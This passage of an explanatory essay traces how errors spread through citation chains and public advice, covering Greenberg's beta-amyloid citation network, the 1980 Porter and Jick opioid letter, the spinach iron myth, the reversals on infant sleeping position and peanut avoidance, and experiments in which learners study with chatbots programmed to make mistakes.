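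Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review article cites four experiments, and ten later papers cite the review. Each of the ten has four citation paths back to an experiment, which makes 40 paths. If another ten papers each cite all of those ten, they add 400 more paths without any new experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

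Greenberg's term "invention" covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. One group of researchers suggested that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting some version of this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing. One study found no β-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three papers reversed its meaning by citing it as confirmation. Those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths over the next ten years.

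The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and obtained nine, all of them funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention. One applicant justified a study by presenting the early appearance of β-amyloid as established, citing a paper in which it was a hypothesis.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and another reader might classify some statements differently. To test how much the bias mattered, he simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also acknowledged comparable critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities in the network, alongside the supportive ones. The bias could arise without dishonesty, because no review article mentioned the critical data, and an author who relied on reviews would not have known it existed.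 The network held 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones, so if a language model were trained on the same papers, most of what its training data said about the claim would be supportive.

Even a sympathetic summary of the study, on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, wrongly described the claim as being about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

Greenberg examined a single claim, but citation bias is common elsewhere. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes his 1987 study, which compared the reference lists of arthritis drug trials with the earlier trials they could have cited. Forty-four lists leaned towards results favourable to the new drug, 22 leaned the other way and ten were neutral. A 2017 review of 52 studies from various disciplines found that statistically significant results attracted 1.6 times as many citations as non-significant ones. Research quality had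 no detectable effect on citation counts. Gøtzsche notes that the reviewers missed his 1987 study, though its title contained one of their search terms.

### Five sentences on opioid addiction

In January 1980, Porter and Jick (1980) published a five-sentence letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and considered one major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

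Four cases among 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. But Porter and Jick did not report doses, lengths of treatment or what happened after the patients went home, so their count offered little guidance on people who take opioids at home for months for back pain. David Juurlink, who led a later analysis of the letter, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases even among the patients studied.

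The letter attracted little notice until a 1986 paper in the journal *Pain* cited it, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*, which draws on a book by the journalist Sam Quinones. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the painkiller OxyContin came on the market.

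*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) examines the 608 articles that had cited the letter by the end of March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed the letter's conclusions. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that people who take opioids for pain seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles (53%) must have done both, since the two counts add up to 322 more than the total. Some made stronger claims, including one that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". Eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

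Magazines, like journals, made the letter's brief count sound like more substantial research. *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, an encyclopedia entry on the letter, reports that *Scientific American* called it an "extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. Critics of the letter's influence can distort it too. *The opioid epidemic*, a review from late 2017, describes how the letter changed attitudes to opioids, but places the four cases of addiction "after leaving the hospital", a period Porter and Jick did not report on.

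Researchers disagree about how much harm these citations did. Leung and colleagues believe that they contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on patient care. Citation counts cannot settle the question, because an author may cite the letter just to fill out an introduction, and a doctor may learn the claim from a sales representative without reading any of the 608 articles. The letter was only part of a wider campaign. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (2024) traces 15 scientific articles through 3,666 documents that supported inaccurate claims about opioids, including the claim that they are rarely addictive.

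"Pseudoaddiction" spread with even less support. It is the idea that some patients who seem addicted are really showing the effects of undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 contributed to or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

In 2017 the *New England Journal of Medicine* added an editor's note to the 1980 letter. The note warns readers, for reasons of public health, that authors have "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy, and links to the analysis by Leung and colleagues. Becker and Fiellin called the step unprecedented. The journal did not retract the letter, and authors often keep citing retracted papers anyway. A warning was arguably the better remedy, since Porter and Jick may have counted correctly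 and the main fault lay in how others used their count.

It is hard to tell whether the note changed anything. Leung and colleagues had already found that supportive citations had become much less common in recent years, so a further fall after 2017 would not prove that the note worked. The note also came 37 years after the letter, and an author who copies the reference from another paper will never see it.

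### Estimating copying from misprints

*Read before you cite!*, by the physicist Mikhail Simkin and the engineer Vwani Roychowdhury, estimates how many authors copy references. The estimate relies on the digits people sometimes mistype when they enter a reference. The same wrong page number in several authors' references is a sign of copying, like the repeated fox terrier comparison.

Suppose that 1,000 papers cite a famous article and 20 of them give the wrong page. One wrong number appears 12 times, another four times, another twice and two others once each. There are five distinct misprints, so at least 15 of the 20 authors copied. On average, each original misprint produced three copies. An author copying a reference cannot see whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should produce about three copies each as well. That leaves one reference in four that an author took from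 the article itself. In general, if T is the total number of misprints and D the number of distinct ones, the share R of authors who consulted the original is roughly:

R ≈ D / T = 5 / 20 = 25%

This estimate treats everyone who introduced a new misprint as having consulted the original, but some of them will have made a fresh mistake while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, correct for this by multiplying the estimate by (N − T) / (N − D), where N is the total number of citations. In the example, the correction lowers the result only from 25% to 24.6%.

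Simkin and Roychowdhury's main real case was a 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. The citations contained 196 misprints, but only 45 distinct ones, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The corrected formula puts the share of citations that were not copied at 22%. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they extended the method to 12 well-known physics papers, used simulations to allow for chance, and concluded that authors had copied about 70–90% of the citations.

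The inference depends on several assumptions:

- Authors seldom make the same misprint independently. Some slips are likelier than others, but there are more than 50 likely ones for a typical reference. A single slip would need to account for about 40% of all misprints to explain the 78 repeats by coincidence.
- The repeats come from different people. Some authors of the 1973 paper's misprinted citations were repeating their own earlier mistakes, and adjusting for this raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%.
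- The database is accurate. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 apparent misprints against the published articles, 16 turned out to be correct there.
- Authors find the reference in other papers' lists, and are equally likely to use any of the papers that already cite the work. This is more reasonable for a famous paper than an obscure one. For a paper with ten citations, the model implies that about four of the citing authors consulted the original.

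Even if the method measures copying well, it does not measure reading. A physicist who studied the 1973 paper as a student could still copy its page number from a colleague's list years later. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper, but they still call them "non-readers". By contrast, they count anyone who took the reference from a trusted database as a reader, which raises their estimate of how many citers read the paper.

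Repeated mistakes in the content of a quotation are better evidence that authors did not check the source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study of a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, which two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, six reproduced all three. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) recounts a similar case. Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, had warned that an inaccurate reference is a worse sin than an incomplete one, and most authors who quoted the warning misquoted it.

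### How often authors misrepresent a source

To measure ordinary mistakes, researchers sample articles and check whether each cited source supports the statement attached to it. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the author has paraphrased. In one minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. An error is major when the source does not support the claim at all. Many studies also count it as an error when an author credits a finding to a review article instead of to the researchers who made it.

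*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, with major errors in 11.9%. Its update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, with major errors in 8.0%.

Almost all of this apparent improvement comes from a change in the calculation. Some studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many statements relied on them. Authors use each reference 1.56 times on average, so dividing errors by references can make the rate too high. If a study checked 100 references and found 20 errors, the old method gives 20%, while the new one divides by an assumed 156 quotations and gives 12.8%. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original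 28 studies, the overall error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in accuracy across quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

The new figure may be somewhat low. Studies that counted quotations directly found errors in 21.5% of them, compared with 12.7% in studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number. Results also vary widely, and a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some researchers still cite the higher estimate. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who, in their study of invented references, put the error rate at about one in four. Invented references have become more common since AI chatbots arrived.

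Even a modest error rate can add up over a long citation chain. Suppose each author relies only on the previous text and has an 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting it. After five steps, the chance that at least one author has done so is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. The chance in real chains may be lower, because a later author can notice a mistake, or higher, because careless authors may be more likely to rely on second-hand sources.

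Researchers usually reconstruct a citation chain when something about the claim looks wrong, so the famous chains, like the famous textbook errors, are not a random sample. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* (2024) compares citations to one paper on folic acid with citations to 19 others from the same laboratory. Authors had cited the folic acid paper inaccurately 70% of the time, against 12.3% for the others. Baethge and Jergas left out studies of single papers to avoid this selection bias. For the same reason, we cannot use the 72% of citing articles that treated Porter and Jick's letter as reassurance to estimate how often authors misuse letters in general.

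### Spinach and the missing decimal point

A correction can spread through a citation chain as easily as the error it is meant to correct. Spinach has about as much iron as other green vegetables and contains substances that make the iron harder to absorb, yet many people believe it is exceptionally rich in iron. The usual explanation for this belief is that a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point, which made the iron content look ten times too high.

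*Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) traced many versions of this explanation to a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* by Terence Hamblin, who wrote that German chemists had discovered the misplaced decimal point in the 1930s. Hamblin gave no reference and did not name the chemists or whoever had made the mistake. The criminologist Mike Sutton had searched for the original in 2010 and found no evidence of it. Sutton thought that contaminated samples or confusion between fresh and dried spinach better explained the high early figures. Confusing the two would be enough to produce a tenfold error, since fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water.

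Hamblin probably did not invent the story. The nutritionist Arnold Bender had suggested in a 1972 lecture that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point", and wrote in a 1977 letter to *The Spectator* that it "appears to have been" based on one. Hamblin repeated the idea four years later without the qualification. Greenberg found the same conversion of hypothesis into fact in the research on muscle disease. Bender's account also became more definite in 1982, again without a reference, and Rekdal could not tell whether Bender had investigated further or been influenced by Hamblin.

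Later authors took the story from Hamblin or from each other, often without saying so. Rekdal points out that their articles then looked like independent confirmation of the decimal error. Their dates for the mistake varied between 1870 and the 1890s, which might have made a careful reader suspicious, but they agreed that it had happened. Some authors stopped giving a source. Anyone checking an AI tutor's answer about spinach could find dozens of articles that confirm the decimal story, most of them written to correct a myth.

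Hamblin also linked the cartoon character Popeye to the supposed iron content of spinach. Sutton found a panel in which Popeye credits vitamin A instead.

A real decimal error may lie behind the story, though it did not concern spinach. A 1939 paper in *Science* on the iron in dried peas and beans misplaced the decimal point in the figure for butter beans. The *Journal of Home Economics* printed the corrected figure in 1940, directly below a summary of research on spinach and other vegetables. Bender, or the Dutch professor he credited with tracing the story, may have remembered the two items as one, but no document shows that either had read that page.

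## Wrong health advice given to millions of parents, and its reversal

The effects of advice on baby care are better recorded than belief in the stories about spinach or Kitty Genovese, which nobody counts. Parents act on the advice within days, and governments register infant deaths. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many doctors and popular authors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which made sudden death more likely. Around 2000, British and American authorities advised keeping peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy, which made those infants more likely to develop a peanut allergy. Medical bodies later reversed both recommendations, and researchers measured the effects of the changes.

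### How front sleeping became standard advice

Sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after investigation. In 1944 the New York pathologist Abramson noted that two-thirds of the infants thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, although most babies slept in other positions. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later the paediatrician Woolley rejected the suffocation theory. He had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also objected that the theory made parents feel guilty.

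*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traces the advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. The researcher who classified each recommendation did not know the publication date. Before the mid-1950s, only one text, from 1943, recommended putting babies to sleep on their front. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share did.

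The best-known author to switch to recommending front sleeping was the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* sold to parents and professionals for decades. In his 1955 edition he recommended that babies sleep on their backs, but in 1956 he recommended the front. He wrote that a baby on its back was "more likely to choke on the vomitus" and might flatten one side of its head. Gilbert and colleagues quote these reasons from the 1958 edition, while Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies' sleeping position* dates them to 1956 and says he kept them until the late 1970s. He was right that front sleepers have rounder heads, but he had no evidence on choking, and later studies have found no clear sign that babies on their backs inhale vomit more often. Many other authors repeated both arguments.

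Some authors disagreed. One warned in 1953 that a baby should never sleep on its abdomen, and another dismissed the practice in 1966 as an American fashion. But front sleeping had become routine in hospitals, and Högberg and Bergström (2000), in *Suffocated prone*, blame the tragedy on turning a routine for patients into advice for everyone. The Dutch adopted front sleeping later and faster. According to *The Politics of Cot Death*, published by the British maternity charity AIMS, two paediatricians praised it at a congress in Vienna in 1971 and persuaded Dutch colleagues, and newspapers repeated the argument the next year. By 1986 the Dutch cot death rate, once very low, had tripled.

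### What researchers could have known by 1970

Most of the evidence on sleeping position comes from case-control studies, in which researchers compare babies who died with similar babies who lived. They express the difference as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (front ÷ back among babies who died) ÷ (front ÷ back among living babies)

Suppose 50 of 100 babies who died slept on their fronts and 50 on their backs, so the odds of front sleeping are 1. Among 100 living babies, 25 slept on their fronts and 75 on their backs, so the odds are one-third. The odds ratio is 3. Because cot death is rare, a baby on its front is about three times as likely to die as one on its back.

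Gilbert and colleagues pooled 40 studies one at a time, in order of publication, to find out when the combined result first became statistically significant. For front versus back sleeping, it was significant after only two studies, published in 1965 and 1970. The pooled odds ratio was 2.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. Because that interval is wide and its lower end is only a small increase in risk, a cautious committee in 1970 might reasonably have asked for another study before reversing the advice. But nobody published one for 16 years, and front sleeping spread during that time.

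Several things hid the danger. Nobody combined the two studies. The leader of the second study doubted his result because it was significant for babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which their parents found them. Another researcher found that 85% of the victims in a large American study had been on their fronts, then claimed, without data on living babies, that this was normal. Several teams collected figures on sleeping position in the 1970s but published them only in 1986 or later. Some grouped back sleepers with side sleepers, who have a somewhat higher risk, which made front sleeping look less dangerous. When recorded cot deaths rose, British officials could attribute the rise to relabelling, because cot death had become a registrable cause of death only in 1971.

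The advice also biased studies of sleeping position. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as better housing or less smoking. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families adopted it, which made it look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. Suppose that front sleeping multiplies the risk by 4.5, and that babies in families who ignore advice have 1.5 times the underlying risk of other babies. While the advice favours front sleeping, a study will show a risk ratio of 4.5 ÷ 1.5, or 3. After the advice changes, the families still using the front position are those at higher risk, so the same study will show 4.5 × 1.5, or 6.75. The real figures were 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in studies from after it. Other explanations are possible, including that parents whose babies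 had died misreported a position they had since learned was dangerous.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated the excess deaths by assuming that without the bad advice, the rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births every year, as it was in the year after the government's campaign. This gave 11,000 excess deaths from 1974 to 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They estimate that there were at least 50,000 excess deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the British calculation crude, and they attribute the whole difference to sleeping position.

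### The campaigns of the early 1990s

The Netherlands began the first national campaign against front sleeping in 1987, and its cot death rate fell by 40%, according to AIMS. In Britain, a study in the county of Avon led by Peter Fleming, published in July 1990, provided the decisive evidence against front sleeping. According to the Lullaby Trust, the charity that funded Fleming's research, the television presenter Anne Diamond lost her four-month-old son in July 1991. He had been sleeping on his front. She flew to New Zealand, where researchers had reached the same conclusion and a campaign was already running, then came home and lobbied ministers alongside the charity. That December the Department of Health launched "Back to Sleep", with two weeks of television and magazine advertising, a letter to all doctors and a leaflet for every new parent.

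Cot deaths fell from 912 in 1991 to 456 in 1992. Hiley and Morley (1994), in *Evaluation of government's campaign to reduce risk of cot death*, checked whether parents had changed what they did. They sent questionnaires to 450 mothers who gave birth before the campaign and 450 who gave birth after it, and more than 85% of each group replied. Babies' sleeping positions had changed, regardless of the mother's education or social class. The campaign had also warned about cigarette smoke. Giving up smoking is harder than changing a baby's sleeping position, and just as many mothers smoked as before, although more of them said that nobody smoked near the baby.

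The United States followed more slowly. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the side or back in 1992, and the national campaign began in June 1994. Willinger, who worked on the campaign, recalled in an interview for NICHD, the federal child-health institute, that the team assembled it in less than a year and took the slogan from Britain. Willinger, Hoffman and Wu (1998) report that front sleeping fell by 66% and cot deaths by about 38% between 1992 and 1996. They caution that this cannot prove that the change in sleeping position caused the fall in deaths. The 1992 advice was itself partly wrong, because side sleeping carried some extra risk. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* notes that the Academy withdrew that option in 1996.

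### Deaths that fell before the campaigns

The campaigns cannot explain the whole decline in sudden infant deaths, because it started before them. Lisonkova, Hutcheon and Joseph (2012), in *Sudden infant death syndrome*, point out that British rates began falling in 1988, three years before "Back to Sleep", and American rates in 1989, five years before the national campaign. Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*, date the peak even earlier, to 1985 in England and Wales and 1980 in the United States. They suggest that falling smoking rates and a recovery in whooping-cough vaccination may have helped.

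Part of the early fall in deaths still comes from sleeping position, because news of the research reached parents before the official advice did. In Avon, where local publicity followed Fleming's research, the share of babies sleeping on their fronts dropped from 58% in 1987–9 to 28% in 1990–1. *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained by changes in sleeping position?* (Wigfield and colleagues, 1992) calculated that this should cut the death rate from 3.5 per 1,000 births to 2.0, and the actual rate fell to 1.7. This is better evidence than the national totals, because the researchers predicted the size of the fall from the change in behaviour.

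The later figures are harder to interpret because the labelling of deaths changed. *Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths* attributes 90% of the fall in the American cot death rate between 1999 and 2001 to doctors and coroners recording similar deaths as suffocation or as unknown causes. A broader count of all sudden unexpected infant deaths, which avoids most of this problem, fell by 44.6% between 1990 and 1998, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, and by only 7.2% between 1999 and 2015. So the large fall of the 1990s was real, and a change in sleeping position probably caused much of it, but earlier publicity and other improvements in infant health contributed alongside the campaigns.

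### Peanuts

The peanut advice was more recent and more official. A British guideline in 1998 and an American one in 2000 recommended keeping allergenic foods from infants at high risk of allergy, and the American Academy of Pediatrics suggested waiting until age three for peanuts. The authorities were responding to a rise in peanut allergy, so their advice cannot have started it, but the rise continued. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 0.4% of American children had the allergy in 1999 and about 2% in 2010.

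Studies repeatedly failed to show any benefit from avoidance, and the American Academy dropped its recommendation in 2008. *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* (Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Academy put nothing in its place. Parents who had heard that peanuts were dangerous now had no official advice on when to introduce them.

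The clue to the right answer came from comparing Jewish children in Britain and Israel. Those in Britain were ten times as likely to have a peanut allergy as those of similar ancestry in Israel, where babies commonly start eating peanut snacks at about seven months. Diet was only one of many differences between the two groups, so the same researchers ran a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). They recruited 640 British infants aged four to ten months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They tested each infant's skin with peanut extract, left out those with a strong reaction, and randomly assigned the rest either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat at least six grams of peanut protein a week, usually as Bamba, an Israeli puffed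 snack.

At age five, nearly all the children ate peanut under medical supervision, so the result did not depend on parents' reports. Among the 530 who had shown no skin reaction at the start, 13.7% of those assigned to avoid peanut were allergic, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it. Among the 98 with a mild reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The families knew which group they were in, but most followed instructions, and dust from the beds of the peanut-eating group contained about 22 times as much peanut as dust from the other group's beds. Random assignment also removed the healthy adopter effect that had confused the research on sleep, because families did not choose their group.

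The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases assembled an expert panel within four months of the trial's publication, took public comments on a draft, and published new guidelines in January 2017 with the support of 25 other organisations. The guidelines recommended that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy eat peanut from as early as four to six months, usually after an allergy test, and that those with milder eczema start at around six months. Families of infants with neither eczema nor food allergy could choose when to start.

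Gupta and colleagues surveyed American paediatricians in 2018. Of the 1,781 who completed the survey, 93% knew of the guidelines, but only 29% of those applied them in full. Among all respondents, 41% chose the right course for all three kinds of infant, and about 4% would still have told the parents of a baby with no eczema or allergy to avoid peanuts. Only 5% of the doctors invited responded, and those interested in allergy were probably more likely to do so, which means awareness across the profession may have been lower.

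The best evidence so far on the reversal's results comes from the medical records of American children under three. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski et al., 2025) compared children who entered the records at different times. Doctors had diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79% of those who entered in 2012–14 (before the trial), 0.53% of those from 2015–17 and 0.45% of those from 2017–19, a 43% drop from the first group to the last. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the lead researchers work, says that early exposure prevented about one food allergy for every 200 infants.

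That estimate holds only if the guidelines caused the fall, which an observational study cannot establish. The researchers compared periods, so anything else that changed between 2012 and 2019 could have contributed, including how readily doctors diagnose an allergy. HCPLive (2025) quotes a warning that the practices in the study may not represent the whole country, and that later studies should confirm the trend with allergy tests and supervised feeding. The trial makes the causal explanation plausible, but its evidence is narrower, since it enrolled only high-risk infants and made sure they ate the peanuts.

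### Two reversals compared

| | Front sleeping | Peanut avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong advice | Popular books and hospital routine | Official guidelines |
| First strong evidence against it | 1970, in two studies that nobody combined | 2015, in one randomised trial |
| New advice | Netherlands 1987, Britain 1991, United States 1992 | United States 2017, after interim advice in 2015 |
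| Delay | 17 to 22 years | Under two years |
| Main route to parents | Television, leaflets, doctors and nurses | Paediatricians, with news coverage of the trial |
| Change in behaviour | American front sleeping down 66% in four years | 29% of aware paediatricians applying the advice in full after nearly two years |

Health authorities moved fairly quickly on both infant sleep and peanuts once they had a large, convincing study. The British campaign began 17 months after the Avon study, and the American guidelines came 23 months after LEAP. The longer delay on infant sleep arose before the Avon study, when nobody was putting the existing evidence together.

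No single body controlled the advice on sleep. Spock could have corrected his own book, but not other books or hospital routines. It took a health department to publicise the new advice widely enough to override them, and Hansard (1995) records a British minister calling television and press advertising "an essential element" because the new advice departed from what most parents did. The organisations behind the new peanut guidelines had more control over the old advice, but they depended on busy doctors to pass on a more complicated message. The instruction to put a baby on its back is short enough for a poster, whereas the peanut guidelines divide infants into three groups, and in the 2018 survey about a third of the doctors using them said that understanding and applying them correctly was a barrier.

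### How far the comparison with an AI tutor holds

Like Spock's book, an AI tutor can give millions of people the same untested explanation. Its developer can correct the error in the tutor and may also be able to message former users directly, whereas no health department could contact all the readers of a book.

People who learned the old advice can still pass it on. The Lullaby Trust's current guidance includes a reply to a parent whose mother says she put her own babies to sleep on their fronts because that was the advice then. But the campaigns could succeed without changing the grandmother's mind, because they only had to reach parents who had a baby that year. Within a year or two, new parents would have replaced almost all of them. A pupil who learns a false account of the seasons at 12 may keep it for 60 years, and no later event forces them to reconsider it. The fast fall in front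 sleeping is therefore a poor guide to how fast a false belief learned at school would fade after a correction.

Parents also had an unusually strong motive to listen, and researchers could measure success by asking what position babies slept in. Above all, each cot death was recorded on a death certificate. Yet the error lasted for decades, even though these deaths were roughly three times as common among babies who slept on their fronts. A false belief about science or history seldom leads to anything officials record. If an AI tutor's mistake about the seasons made one pupil in ten lose one mark in a 100-mark exam, the national average would fall by a tenth of a mark, far less than it might move from one year's paper to the next. Comparing pupils who use the tutor with those who don't could hide even a larger effect if the keenest pupils use it most.

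## Experiments with learners whose chatbot makes mistakes

A tutor's mistake that loses a few pupils a mark would not be visible in national exam results, but researchers can measure its effect directly. They program a chatbot to make a particular error, let people study with it, and compare their work with that of people whose chatbot got the point right. This gives a first estimate of how often learners who meet an error adopt it. Two teams presented experiments with faulty tutors at the same conference in July 2025, and their results seem to conflict.

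### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in an online learning site, and programmed it to make a specific factual error on certain topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small cash bonus for using it.

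Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's institute. When they encountered errors, their average accuracy on the practice problems was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% on the same problems in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often participants took up the chatbot's errors. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the errors spoiled between half (a fall from 60% to 30%) and about 62% (a fall from 66% to 25%) of the answers that would have been right. The groups may have differed somewhat, because the study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it did not rely on full random assignment. The estimate may also overstate how often participants believed the errors, since they could copy a claim from the chatbot into a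 practice problem without taking it in.

The 15% figure has the opposite weakness, because some people may have noticed an error without reporting it. But these participants were told to report any problem, given a button for doing so and offered a bonus. Ordinary users have less reason to report errors, which is a problem for any developer who relies on them to find faults.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with the error, or may hold the same misconception. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially on new topics, and Li thinks its fluent and confident style encouraged this assumption. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

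Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and people who knew little statistics. Li suggests that teachers might withhold chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introduce them later for revision.

### Mathematics feedback that was wrong every time

In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Everyone solved twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. In the second group, half of the feedback messages contained an error, and in the third, all of them did. The fourth group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same two questions before and after each lesson.

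Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always contained errors, and both groups improved more than learners who got no feedback. Those whose feedback always contained errors also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than those who got no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising faulty messages.

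Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed something was wrong, spent longer working it out and learned from the effort. That is plausible, but the researchers varied only the feedback, so they cannot separate the benefit of extra effort from other explanations. They also used identical questions before and after, so it is hard to know whether learners could have solved a new problem of the same kind.

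The published summary contradicts itself on how useful learners found the faulty feedback. It first reports that the group with constant errors found the feedback more useful than the groups with fewer or no errors did, but then concludes that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. Readers therefore cannot use the experiment to judge whether learners' satisfaction would reveal a bad tutor.

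### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the teams made different comparisons. Li's team compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, while the most surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues compares faulty feedback with none. If learners scored 40% without help, 50% with faulty feedback and 65% with accurate feedback, Steinbach's team could report a benefit from faulty feedback and Li's team a harm, without either being wrong.

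The errors in the two studies may also have differed in how much of a message they affected. Steinbach and colleagues counted a message as erroneous if it contained an error, but such a message can still be mostly right. For example, a worked solution with an arithmetic slip at the end still shows the learner which method to use. Li's team, by contrast, designed errors about the topics the participants were studying.

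Some errors are also easier to see than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing explanations that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. A student who enters 0.30 euros and is marked wrong because the answer is 30 cents will probably notice the mistake and be annoyed. There is no such sign of a mistake when a student reads the false claim that a significant result has less than a 5% probability of being due to chance. Learners can often check a mathematics answer by redoing the calculation, but a wrong definition may agree with everything else they have read.

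Errors in every message are probably easier to notice than occasional ones. Learners can stop trusting a tutor that gives them one faulty explanation after another, but if it is usually right, they have to judge each answer separately. This might explain why Steinbach and colleagues list significant gains for two of the feedback groups but not for the third, which had errors in half of its messages. With only about 63 people in each group, though, a real gain could also miss significance by chance.

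Prior knowledge helped in both experiments, and it also helped children in *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, in which Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 English primary pupils work with a robot that used ChatGPT to answer mathematics questions. Most pupils could tell the robot's right answers from its wrong ones. Those who had solved the problem correctly themselves did better, but they were also the pupils who least needed a tutor.

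Learners can benefit from errors when they know about them. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, link the Steinbach result to earlier research in which pupils understood more deeply when they corrected wrong solutions than when they studied only right ones. In such classroom exercises, the teacher normally tells pupils that the solution is wrong. An AI tutor that repeats a textbook myth gives no such warning, so Li's experiment is the better guide to the effects of a systematic error.

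### Disclaimers, uncertainty and shorter answers

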